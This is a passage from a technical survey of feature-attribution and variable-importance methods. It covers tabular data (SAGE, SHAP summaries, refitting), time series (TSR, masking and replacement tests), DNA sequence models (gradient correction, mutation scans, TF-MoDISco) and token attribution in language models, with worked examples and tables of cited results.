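Permutation importance and marginal SAGE measure what the model uses. Conditional permutation importance and refitting measure what a feature adds once all the others are known, so both copies score zero. Conditional SAGE splits the credit for the shared information between the copies. The error disappears as soon as $x_2$ and either copy are known. The three features can be added in six orders. $x_2$ completes such a pair in four of them and each copy does so in one, so $x_2$ gets 4/6 of the credit and each copy gets 1/6.

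### A dispute over what should score zero

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes, as a minimal requirement for any global measure, that a feature should score zero exactly when it provides no information about the target beyond what the other features provide. Conditional SAGE does not meet this requirement. In one example, the target is a multiple of one feature, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. The second feature adds nothing once the first is known, but conditional SAGE would give it 18% of the credit even with perfect estimation.

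Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose, as it does for conditional SHAP values. Covert and colleagues say that crediting features the model doesn't use may sometimes be desirable. The minimal requirement has its own problem, since it gives zero to both copies of an essential feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no column is an exact function of the others. Near copies still cause a milder version of the problem, as both get very low scores.

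They also prove that, under squared error and with the best possible model, refitting gives exactly half the conditional permutation importance, as in the product example, where the values are 1 and 2. They conclude that classifying measures by whether they shuffle, refit or average is misleading, because methods from different classes can estimate the same quantity.

Their most controversial claim concerns ordinary permutation importance. Ewald and colleagues hold that it is unsuited to finding out whether a feature adds information beyond the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the best possible model doesn't use a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling that feature has no effect. They tested this on a dataset of daily bicycle hire that Ewald and colleagues had also used. Permutation importance gave the year a score of zero, whereas conditional SAGE did not. (Ewald and colleagues'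 version of the data also includes the number of days since the start of 2011, from which the year follows.)

The proof is about an ideal model, however. Applying it to actual models requires assuming that they stop depending on uninformative features as the training data grow. The linear model with the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ was very accurate but still depended on two uninformative features. A permutation importance well above zero is therefore good evidence that the model uses a feature, but weaker evidence that the feature carries information about the target.

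### What the mean hides

People usually use mean absolute SHAP to get an overview of a model. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten used mean absolute SHAP or an equivalent average somewhere in their work. Some already knew that such averages can hide rare but large effects, like that of blood protein in the mortality model.

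Okeson and colleagues compared it with three other summaries of the same SHAP values. The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest scores, so a single unusual person can determine it. The typical range leaves out the extremes by running from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The frequency in the top three is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

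They applied the four summaries to two models. One used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES health data to predict the risk of death, like the mortality model described earlier.

On the Adult data, capital gain had the third-highest mean absolute score, 0.73, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital gain mattered a great deal to a minority, but its high mean made it look important for everybody. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. In the health data, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked highly by typical range, which suggests that it affected a larger group of people.

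These summaries can show that a subgroup exists but not who belongs to it, so a developer worried about older patients, for example, would still have to compute the scores for those patients separately.

Seven of the ten developers then took part in a second round of interviews. They first saw a notebook with the usual ranking and plots of the individual scores, then one that added the other three rankings. For each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist and what they would do next to debug it.

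The extra rankings made them less sure of their first answers, as intended. Five of the seven used disagreements between rankings as a starting point for finding problems or new insights. One investigated a feature that was often in the top three and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible reading that probably reflects missing or mistyped values. Another was unsure which of the four rankings to trust, and several worried about how long comparing them would take.

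The study was small, and everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some participants may have reconsidered their answers because they were asked the same questions twice. The second notebook also explained what each new ranking was good for. Still, the first notebook already included the plots of individual scores, and participants gave overconfident answers anyway. Summary plots contain much of the missing information, but people don't necessarily notice it.

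All four summaries also do not capture interactions. The sum $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ has Shapley values of $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, which are 0.5 or −0.5, as they are for the product $x_1x_2$. The mean absolute scores, both ranges and the top-three frequencies are the same for the two models, although raising $x_1$ always raises the sum and raises the product only half the time.

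Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose the *φ-Table*, which would distinguish these models. It lists the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP and the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts the model's output from those features. It also reports the coefficients' uncertainty and stability, and how much of the output's variance the regression explains. For the sum, both standardized coefficients would be 0.71 and the regression would explain all the variance. The coefficients and explained variance would all be 0 for the product, so a reader would see from the table that the features matter but have no overall direction. The confidence intervals call for some caution because Kim and colleagues do not adjust them for having first selected the features by their SHAP values.

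### Choosing a measure for a task

An analyst needs attributions for a person's row to explain a decision about that person. Measures of accuracy aren't available when a lender decides on a loan, because the lender doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay. Global rankings can also mislead, as the Adult model's ranking did about capital gain.

Refitting is the most direct match for feature selection because it measures how much accuracy is lost when a column is removed and the model is retrained. But it tests only one column at a time. In the example with the copied column, refitting gives both $x_1$ and $x_3$ a score of zero, although dropping both would ruin the model. The analyst should therefore drop one and recalculate the scores.

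Covert and colleagues tested how well the summed scores of a set of features predicted the performance of models retrained on that set. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.26 for refitting and 0.957 for both permutation importance and SAGE. Refitting did even worse on breast cancer genes and handwritten digits, with correlations at or below zero. SAGE was the best or nearly the best on all five datasets, but its lead over permutation importance was never more than 0.003, so permutation importance, which is much simpler, may be good enough for a first selection.

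Many scientists instead discard features with a low mean absolute SHAP. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can go wrong even if a feature's score is zero in every row. Their example uses points on a ring, but three kinds of row are enough. Take the function $f = x_1(1 - 4x_2)$ and marginal removal:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of rows | Output | SHAP for $x_1$ | SHAP for $x_2$ |
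|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 25% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals $x_1$ in every real row, but $x_2$ gets all the credit. This happens because marginal removal uses the row (1, 1), which never occurs in the data and where the function outputs −3. When only $x_1 = 1$ is known, marginal removal averages the outputs 1 and −3 to get −1. Revealing $x_1$ first therefore changes the expected output by −1, and revealing it second changes it by +1, so the two changes cancel and $x_1$ gets no credit.

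Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the analyst can prevent this by shuffling every column separately and computing the SHAP values on the shuffled table. That table includes rows such as (1, 1), where $x_1$ has a SHAP value of −2, and the mean absolute SHAP of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP is still close to zero after the shuffling, removing the feature will hardly change the model's output. This guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact values. However, a feature with a high mean absolute SHAP may still be redundant.

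An auditor may want to know whether a model uses a certain column, such as an applicant's sex. Importance measures based on accuracy can miss this. With the noise target, the model's output depends entirely on $x_1$ and $x_2$, yet both have a permutation importance of 0. It is safer to use mean absolute SHAP on shuffled columns, together with the range or top-three frequency to catch effects on small groups.

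If the auditor wants to know why a model performs badly, SAGE is more useful because its values can be negative. Covert and colleagues deliberately corrupted single columns in a Portuguese bank's marketing data. When they moved every month forward by one, the SAGE value for month fell far below its level on the intact data, which pointed to the faulty column. Converting call durations from minutes to seconds or hours also visibly changed the SAGE value for duration.

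Learning about the world requires a more precise question. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to understand a disease from several biomarkers. To find out whether one biomarker is associated with the disease, the doctor can test it alone or train a model on it alone. To find out whether it is worth measuring in addition to the others, the doctor needs to refit the model without it or use conditional permutation importance. The answers can differ in either direction. A copy of a useful biomarker is informative alone but adds nothing to the original, while the features in the product example are useless alone but predict the output perfectly together.

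The scores also have to reflect more than chance patterns in the sample. Ewald and colleagues advise computing them on data the model wasn't trained on, since pure noise can look important in the training data. Burk and colleagues distinguish between a feature's importance to one trained model, to a training procedure and to the process that generated the data. Conclusions about a procedure require retraining on many samples, because rankings can change from one trained model to the next. With many features, the analyst also has to correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 irrelevant genes would produce about 50 false discoveries.

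Tests based on SHAP values often cover only the trained model. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) treats the Shapley values of people outside the training data as independent samples, which makes standard tests possible, but notes that these tests leave out the uncertainty from training. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) instead construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP of the best possible prediction function, which no earlier method could do. Averaging the SHAP values of a trained model gives a biased estimate of this quantity, and the bias shrinks too slowly for ordinary intervals to be valid.

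Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that correct the bias. They also replace the absolute value, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows. Their method requires that any combination of values from different rows be possible, so it doesn't apply to tables with duplicate columns or impossible combinations of values.

Even a high score with a narrow confidence interval doesn't establish that a feature causes the outcome. For example, a symptom may predict a disease, but treating the symptom will not cure the patient.

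## Time series: which variable, at which moment

An attribution for a time series scores each variable at each time step, so a recording of 50 variables over 50 steps gets 2,500 scores. Mean absolute SHAP and the other global measures rely on a column meaning the same thing in every row. Here a column is one variable at one step, such as heart rate at step 12. Heart rate is the same variable for every patient, but step 12 may fall in the middle of one patient's crisis and hours before another's.

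Averaging attributions at each time step across recordings can hide what the individual attributions show. Suppose a 5-step event decides each prediction and is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 50-step recording. A perfect attribution gives those 5 steps a score of 1 and the rest 0. The average over many recordings is about 0.1 at almost every step, as if timing didn't matter.

Aligning the recordings first can help. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) studied electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It used one representative beat per recording, which software built by lining up all the beats, so a given position falls at roughly the same phase of the heartbeat in every patient. But many events, such as a fault in a machine, have no landmark to align on.

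### The 2020 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested attribution methods on artificial data in which they knew which entries were informative. Each sample had 50 variables and 50 time steps. They generated the background with one of seven random processes, ranging from plain noise to waves and series in which each value depends on the previous one. In most datasets, they then added 1 to the informative entries for one class and subtracted 1 from them for the other.

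| Arrangement | Informative entries |
|---|---|
| Middle box | A block of variables and steps, in the same place in every sample |
| Moving box | A block whose place changes from sample to sample |
| Rare time | Most variables, but only during a short window |
| Rare feature | A few variables, during most of the series |
| Positional | The position of the informative entries, not their value, determines the class |

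The larger boxes covered more than 35% of all entries, the smaller ones less than 10%, and those in the two rare arrangements less than 5%. Combining these variations with the seven processes gave 70 datasets. Ismail and colleagues also turned images of handwritten digits into series by treating one axis as time.

They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads one step at a time and keeps a memory; an LSTM with an attention mechanism; a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis; and a transformer. They applied ten attribution methods to each, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and approximations of Shapley values, and used random scores as a control. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%, so that a poor attribution couldn't simply reflect a poor model.

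Ismail and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top-ranked saliency that fell on informative entries, and recall, the share of the informative entries' saliency that the top-ranked entries captured. They calculated both at many cut-offs and summarized them by the areas under the curves. They also replaced the top-ranked entries with new samples from the process that generated the background, and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

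The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method, and no method clearly outperformed the others. Many scores were little better than random. For the LSTM, replacing the top-ranked entries reduced accuracy about as fast as replacing random ones.

The methods were much better at finding the right time step than the right variable. Within an informative step, they gave nearly every variable a high score, so recall across variables was very high and precision very low. The methods that caused the steepest falls in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not guarantee a good attribution.

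### Why the variables blur together

Ismail and colleagues concluded that attributions fail when a model's input has both a time axis and a variable axis, because the methods conflate the two. Their evidence came from presenting the same data in different ways. When they treated a series as an image and gave it to an ordinary convolutional network, the gradients highlighted the informative entries. A TCN also gave clear maps for a digit laid out as one variable over 784 steps, but not for the same digit laid out as 2 variables over 392 steps or 28 variables over 28 steps. They left the mathematical mechanism open. The comparison with images also changes the network, so it can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the model.

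Part of the pattern could arise without any error in the attributions. Suppose a network adds up all 2,500 entries and predicts the class from the sign of the total. If 100 entries are informative and the background is plain noise, the informative entries shift the total by 100 in one direction or the other, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 50. The network would be right 98% of the time and pass the 95% filter. Because it treats every entry alike, a gradient map that gave every entry the same score would describe it correctly.

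The trained networks were evidently more selective about time than this. But a network that summed the variables within each time step and then gave some steps more weight would produce the reported high recall and low precision across variables.

Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) raise the opposite objection in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. A good network may need only a fraction of the informative entries, and an attribution that correctly identified this fraction would have low recall. In both cases, precision and recall measure agreement with the process that generated the data, which may differ from what the network uses.

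### Temporal saliency rescaling

Because the methods were better at finding important time steps than important variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which scores the steps first and the variables second. TSR can be used with any attribution method. Let $R_{i,t}(X)$ be that method's score for variable $i$ at step $t$ of the series $X$.

First, set every variable at step $t$ to zero, recompute the whole attribution, and add up how much all the scores change:

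$$\Delta_t = \sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(X \text{ with step } t \text{ set to zero})\big|$$

Next, for each step where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the method does the same for one variable at a time, which gives $\Delta_{i,t}$. The final score is the product $\Delta_t \cdot \Delta_{i,t}$, and steps below the threshold get a score of zero. For the single-variable step, the comment in the published pseudocode describes masking the variable at step $t$, but the formula sets the variable to zero throughout the series.

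For example, take a linear model with two variables and two steps, and use gradient times input as the underlying method. Setting an entry to zero changes only that entry's score, so the calculation is short:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, original score | 4 | 1 |
| Temperature, original score | 1 | 1 |
| Time score | 5 | 2 |
| Heart rate, rescaled | 20 | 2 |
| Temperature, rescaled | 5 | 2 |

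Rescaling widens the gap between the steps, but heart rate at step 1 still has four times the score of temperature. So rescaling can't correct the ranking of variables within a step for a linear model. With plain gradients, every rescaled score would be zero, because a linear model's gradient never changes. Any improvement in the ranking of variables has to come from the model's nonlinear behaviour. The rescaled scores also have no sign and don't satisfy completeness.

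In tests with a TCN, adding TSR to plain gradients raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving box. Deep SHAP, a Shapley approximation and the best of the standard methods shown alongside it, reached 0.344 and 0.288. Average precision with TSR was only 0.381 and 0.326. On the larger boxes, even random scores would have a precision of about 0.35. TSR also improved the maps from most other methods, but not those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

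The cost depends on how many steps pass the threshold. With $T$ steps, $N$ variables and a share $\alpha$ of steps ruled out, TSR needs about

$$T + T(1-\alpha)N$$

extra attributions. For a 50-by-50 series, that is 2,550 if every step passes and 300 if one in ten does. A cheaper variant scores each variable once for the whole series and needs only $T + N$, or 100. However, it can't detect that a variable matters at one moment and not at another, except through the time score that all variables share.

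### Newer methods and a test that cancels itself out

Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, made the idea faster to compute by measuring the change in the model's output instead of the change in an attribution. They tested it on forecasts of electricity use and road traffic made from the previous 96 hours of data, using more recent networks, including one built on a pretrained language model. They replaced the top-ranked entries with random values and recorded how much the forecasts changed, then repeated the test, replacing all the other entries instead. WinTSR had the best average rank among 11 methods on both tasks. TSR came fourth and third, but took too long to run on the language-model network.

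Occlusion of single entries came second on both tasks, ahead of most methods designed for time series. WinTSR multiplies these occlusion scores by a time score that is the same for every variable in a time step, so it ranks the variables within a step exactly as occlusion does, apart from chance differences in the random replacements. Its lead must therefore come from ranking the time steps better.

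Many other recent methods learn a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each entry to keep. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking methods as the dominant approach for time series. Dynamask discourages abrupt changes in the mask between neighbouring steps. ExtrMask learns both the mask and the values that replace the masked entries.

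Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that the usual tests have unfairly favoured such methods. Suppose removing one entry lowers a patient's predicted risk from 0.6 to 0.4, and removing a second raises it back to 0.6. Both entries affect the prediction, but a test that removes them together records no change. Jang et al. instead remove entries one by one and add up the sizes of the changes.

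One comparison of the tests used a network that predicts deaths from hospital records. In the usual test, masking the top 10% of entries left 93.0% of predictions unchanged for ExtrMask and 97.4% for integrated gradients ranked by absolute value, so ExtrMask looked better. Ranking the same integrated gradients by signed value, so that the top entries all pushed the prediction in the same direction, lowered the figure to 85.5%. In the cumulative test, integrated gradients ranked by absolute value scored 0.342, ExtrMask 0.204, and the newer methods TimeX++ and ContraLSP 0.027 and 0.013.

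The cumulative test also has a weakness, because it gives credit for any change in the output, even if the output changes only because the altered series is unlike anything in the training data.

Integrated gradients can also have this problem. With a baseline of zero, the straight-line path shrinks the whole series at once, so every peak keeps its place and shape but becomes unnaturally small. Jang and colleagues' method, TIMING, shrinks random segments and leaves the rest intact. This raised the cumulative score from 0.342 to 0.366 on the hospital data and from 0.752 to 1.578 on data from boilers, but it loses completeness.

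### Filling a gap in time

Replacing a stretch of a time series with zeros or means usually creates an unrealistic series. If the analyst has standardized the data, zero is the mean, so both replacements produce the same flat line. If that line replaces a heartbeat's spike in an ECG, a network might treat it as a sign of disease rather than as missing information.

Šimić and colleagues found that, with an unsuitable replacement, a tiny alteration anywhere in the input could drop a network's confidence from 1 to 0. In a test that removes only the top-ranked entries, this drop would look like a success for the attribution. They therefore run a second test that removes the lowest-ranked entries first. If confidence falls equally fast in both tests, the replacement is causing the drop. They compared 23 kinds of replacement, 12 attribution methods and 5 network designs, and found that no replacement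 or attribution method was best in every case. They recommend using several replacements.

When the mean is not zero, replacing masked entries with zeros instead of means can make a large difference. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports model performance after masking the top 10% of entries. When Dynamask selected the entries on one real dataset, performance was 0.816 with means and 0.361 with zeros. Masking random entries left it at about 0.94 either way, so zeros lowered performance mainly at the points Dynamask selected. On another dataset, performance with Dynamask was 0.488 for both replacements.

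*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing stretch with a plausible one from a statistical model. It scores whole regions, such as the spike in a heartbeat, instead of single time steps, and it scores fixed facts about a patient, such as age, on the same scale. In a network that detects thickening of the heart muscle, age had a larger average absolute score than any region of the ECG, which an attribution restricted to the signal would have missed.

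They measured how well each method's scores predicted the change in output when a region was removed, first with realistic replacements and then with unrealistic ones:

| Data and method | Realistic | Unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial series, GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 |
| Artificial series, integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 |
| Heartbeats, GRAIL | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Heartbeats, KernelSHAP | 0.662 | 0.478 |

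On the artificial series, changing the type of replacement reverses the ranking of the methods. Each method does best when the test removes information in the way the method assumes. Menadjiev and colleagues say that GRAIL also performs best on real data with unrealistic replacements, but on heartbeats it scored below 8 of the 12 other methods. Its realistic replacements are also imperfect, because the statistical model's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate. The full method takes about 18 seconds per heartbeat.

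Realism also doesn't settle what an attribution should measure. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers series of two steps in which $x_2$ is always a fixed multiple of $x_1$, such as half. The models $\beta x_2$ and $\beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1)$ give the same output for every real series because the term in parentheses is zero. All eight methods tested, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, gave $x_1$ a nonzero score in the second model.

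The paper counts this as a failure because $x_1$ adds nothing once $x_2$ is known. The reverse is also true, so by this criterion both should score zero, as with copied columns in a table. Near copies are common in time series because neighbouring values are often nearly the same.

### Does the failure persist in current models?

None of these later studies repeats the full 2020 comparison with current networks, so it is still unknown whether attribution methods find the moment but not the variable in those networks. Attribution does not always fail on time series, though. Jang and colleagues used an artificial dataset with three variables in which the one that matters switches over time. Integrated gradients had a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 0.433, and ContraLSP reached 0.970 and 0.851. But their network was a small recurrent one, and choosing among three variables is much easier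 than choosing among 50.

Some newer networks may have the opposite problem. In *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025), the attention weights of iTransformer, a forecasting transformer, did not reveal the important time steps in artificial data. Integrated gradients did better at finding its important variables. These results make sense because iTransformer's attention compares whole variables with one another rather than time steps. They also fit the 2020 finding that the network's design matters more than the attribution method.

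Finding the moment can be hard even with a single variable. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) placed a pattern such as a pulse or a wave at a random position in each series. They trained two convolutional networks and applied gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. In seven of eight datasets, the attributions located the pattern better for the class in which it was taller or longer. In the eighth, the pattern was a raised level that lasted longer in one class, and the attributions for that class were close to random.

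Baer and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between how well attributions located the pattern and how much the predictions changed when they replaced the top-ranked steps. The two tests often differed on which class had the better attributions. Either could be misleading, since replacements can be unrealistic and a network may not use the pattern as intended. In *xaitimesynth*, a paper on software for generating such data, Baer (2026) warns that networks can exploit accidental differences between the classes, such as differences in the signal's overall statistics.

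On real ECGs, Arends and colleagues found low agreement between families of attribution methods across 90 accurate networks. They also replaced the learned weights of one network with random ones, layer by layer. Most attributions lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from plain gradients and SmoothGrad still resembled them after every layer had been randomized. Part of these attributions therefore reflects the heartbeat and the network's structure rather than anything the network learned.

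## DNA and text: attributions for discrete symbols

Letters of DNA and words can't change by small amounts, as a heart rate can. A mutation, for example, replaces one of the letters A, C, G and T with another. Gradients describe how a network's output responds to very small changes in its input, so for DNA and text they describe changes that never happen. Networks still have gradients for these inputs because they first convert the symbols into numbers, and the meaning of the gradient depends on the conversion used.

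### Four numbers that add up to one

One-hot coding, the usual way to convert DNA to numbers, gives each position four numbers, one per letter. The letter that is present gets a 1 and the others get 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always add up to 1, but the gradient has a separate component for each, as if they could vary independently. Part of the gradient therefore describes how the model's output would change if all four rose together, for example to (1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which no sequence could produce.

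In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) point out that training does not control this part of the gradient. For example, adding the term $5(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$ for one position to a trained network's output changes no predictions, because the term is zero for every real sequence, but it raises every gradient entry at that position by 5.

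Their correction removes the uncontrolled part. The valid inputs at one position lie in a flat space, and the direction $n = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ is perpendicular to it. The component of the gradient $G$ along $n$ is

$$(G\cdot n)\,n = \tfrac14\,(G_A+G_C+G_G+G_T)\,(1,1,1,1) = (\mu,\mu,\mu,\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the four entries. Removing this component therefore means subtracting the mean gradient from each entry:

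$$G_a^{\text{corrected}} = G_a - \mu$$

Suppose a sequence has an A at some position, and the gradient there is (2, 6, 3, 1), with a mean of 3:

| | A (present) | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrected gradient | −1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Estimated change if this letter replaces the A | 0 | +4 | +1 | −1 |

Gradient times input gives the A a score of 2 before the correction and −1 after it. The uncorrected score compares A with a position that has no letter, while the corrected score compares it with the average of the four letters and is negative because A is below average. The last row is the same for both gradients because it subtracts one entry from another, which cancels the mean.

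Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, in which they planted short patterns that determined the class. They trained four network designs 50 times each. The correction consistently brought the attributions closer to the planted patterns for plain gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods. They call the improvement substantial, but Majdandzic and Koo (2021), in *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, had described it as "quite modest, though very consistent" on the same kind of data.

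The geometry supports the more modest description. If the gradient makes an angle $\theta$ with the space of valid inputs, the correction can raise the cosine similarity between the gradient and the truth by at most $1 - \cos\theta$. In the 2021 experiments, the angles at the planted patterns had a standard deviation of about 25 degrees, and an angle of that size allows a gain of at most 0.09. At 60 degrees the gain could reach 0.5, but in 2023 only 5–15% of positions had larger angles. (The angle in the example above is 58 degrees.) Angles tended to be larger outside the planted patterns, so the correction, which takes one line of code, is particularly useful for removing false highlights.

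Whether integrated gradients needs the correction depends on the baseline. With a baseline of all zeros, which Majdandzic and colleagues used, the path runs through positions such as (0.5, 0, 0, 0), whose entries don't add up to 1. If the baseline is another sequence, such as a shuffled copy of the original, the entries at each position add up to 1 along the whole path. Adding up the scores at a position then cancels any amount that all four gradient entries share.

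### Trying every mutation

A more direct method is to make every possible single-letter change and run the network on each result. Biologists call this in silico saturation mutagenesis. A sequence of $L$ letters has $3L$ such mutants. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* (2025) applied the method to promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells begin reading a gene, and changed 80 positions in each, giving 240 mutants per promoter.

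Every mutant is a possible DNA sequence, so the network's behaviour on invalid inputs doesn't matter. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (2026) still subtracts the mean over the four letters from its mutation scores, but only to compare each letter with the average letter.

The gradient can approximate the whole scan in one forward and one backward pass. The estimated effect of a mutation is the gradient entry for the new letter minus the entry for the old one, as in the last row of the table. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* derives this estimate and warns that it can fail where the output has saturated. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, found that the approximate scans resembled the real ones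 about as closely as scans from different trained models resembled each other. The approximation is good enough for many purposes, but the comparison also shows that retraining the model can noticeably change a scan. Gradient attributions may change even more. *Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning* (2026) compared four methods and found that mutation scans depended least on the network's design and training settings.

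Like occlusion, mutation scans change one thing at a time, so they can miss redundant patterns. Suppose a sequence contains two copies of a pattern and either is enough to produce the network's output. Damaging one copy leaves the output unchanged, so every letter in both gets a score of zero. Testing pairs of mutations would reveal the copies, but a 200-letter sequence has 179,100 possible pairs. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (2019) makes this objection to scans in general.

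### From single sequences to motifs

Biologists usually want to know which patterns a network responds to across thousands of sequences. Many of these are motifs, short stretches of DNA where particular proteins bind and turn genes up or down. A motif can appear anywhere in a sequence, on either strand and with small variations in its letters, so averaging the attributions at each position across sequences would blur it, just as averaging blurs events in a time series.

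Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a program that uses attributions to line up the patterns. It adds up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence and keeps windows whose totals are unlikely to be noise, which it can estimate from attributions for shuffled sequences. It then cuts out the highest-scoring segments with a few letters on either side, compares them with one another on both strands, and groups those that match. Analysts can then align the segments in each group so that corresponding letters have the same position, and average them.

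The program compares segments using a continuous version of the Jaccard similarity, which divides the amount of score that two segments share by the amount they cover together. Shrikumar and colleagues show how this differs from ordinary correlation, using a segment with the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). A second segment has the same 4 but zeros everywhere else, and a third matches the first everywhere except at the 4, where it has a zero. Correlation gives the second segment a higher similarity to the first than the third, at 0.98 against 0.87, although the second agrees with the first in only one place out of seven. The continuous Jaccard similarity is 4/11 for the second segment and 7/11 for the third.

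The program also works better when given scores for absent letters. Gradient times input scores these letters as zero, but the gradient alone estimates the score each would have if it were present. Two segments with different letters can therefore match if the network was sensitive to the same pattern in both.

This can reduce a very large number of attributions to a short list. *Promoter sequence and architecture determine expression variability and confer robustness* merged 18,035 segments from promoters of genes with steady activity into 41 groups, and 21,942 from promoters of genes with variable activity into 47. It then compared the groups with a database of known motifs. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* (2025) set the number of segments to a million.

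### One score for a word

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each by an embedding, a learned list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A gradient method therefore scores each number in the embedding. These scores have no meaning to a reader, so the analyst has to combine them into one score per token.

One way to score a token is to take the length of the gradient vector, which measures sensitivity. Another, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient entry by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. The two scores can be very different. If a token's embedding is (2, −1, 0.5) and the gradient is (1, 3, 2), the gradient's length is 3.7, but the products are 2, −3 and 1, which add up to 0. Moving this embedding slightly could change the output a lot, but shrinking it slightly towards zero would barely change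 the output.

Neither score measures the effect of swapping one word for another. As with DNA, one can estimate that effect by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. But word embeddings are too far apart for this estimate to be reliable, and testing every swap is impractical. Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so testing every single-token swap in a 100-token prompt would take nearly 13 million runs.

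Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared several methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token, which should fall. Then they replaced all the other tokens instead, in which case the probability should stay high. The second result minus the first, over a range of cut-offs, gives a score for each method:

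| Method | Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain gradients did no better than random scores on either task, probably because they measure sensitivity to movement in every direction around an embedding, and most of those directions lead to no word. Jantsch and colleagues' method starts with the vector that represents the correct answer and carries it backward through a simplified, linear version of the network. A token's score is the product of its embedding and the vector that arrives at its position. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass. Its lead was large on film reviews but small on SQuAD.

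### No word means "nothing"

Contributions are measured against a baseline, but every word carries some information. An embedding of zeros corresponds to no token, so an ordinary language model never receives one during training. The end-of-text token does appear in training, but it marks an ending. Deleting a word can also change the meaning of the words around it. Removing "not" from "not good" leaves "good", which has the opposite meaning, so the deletion compares two claims instead of a claim with its absence.

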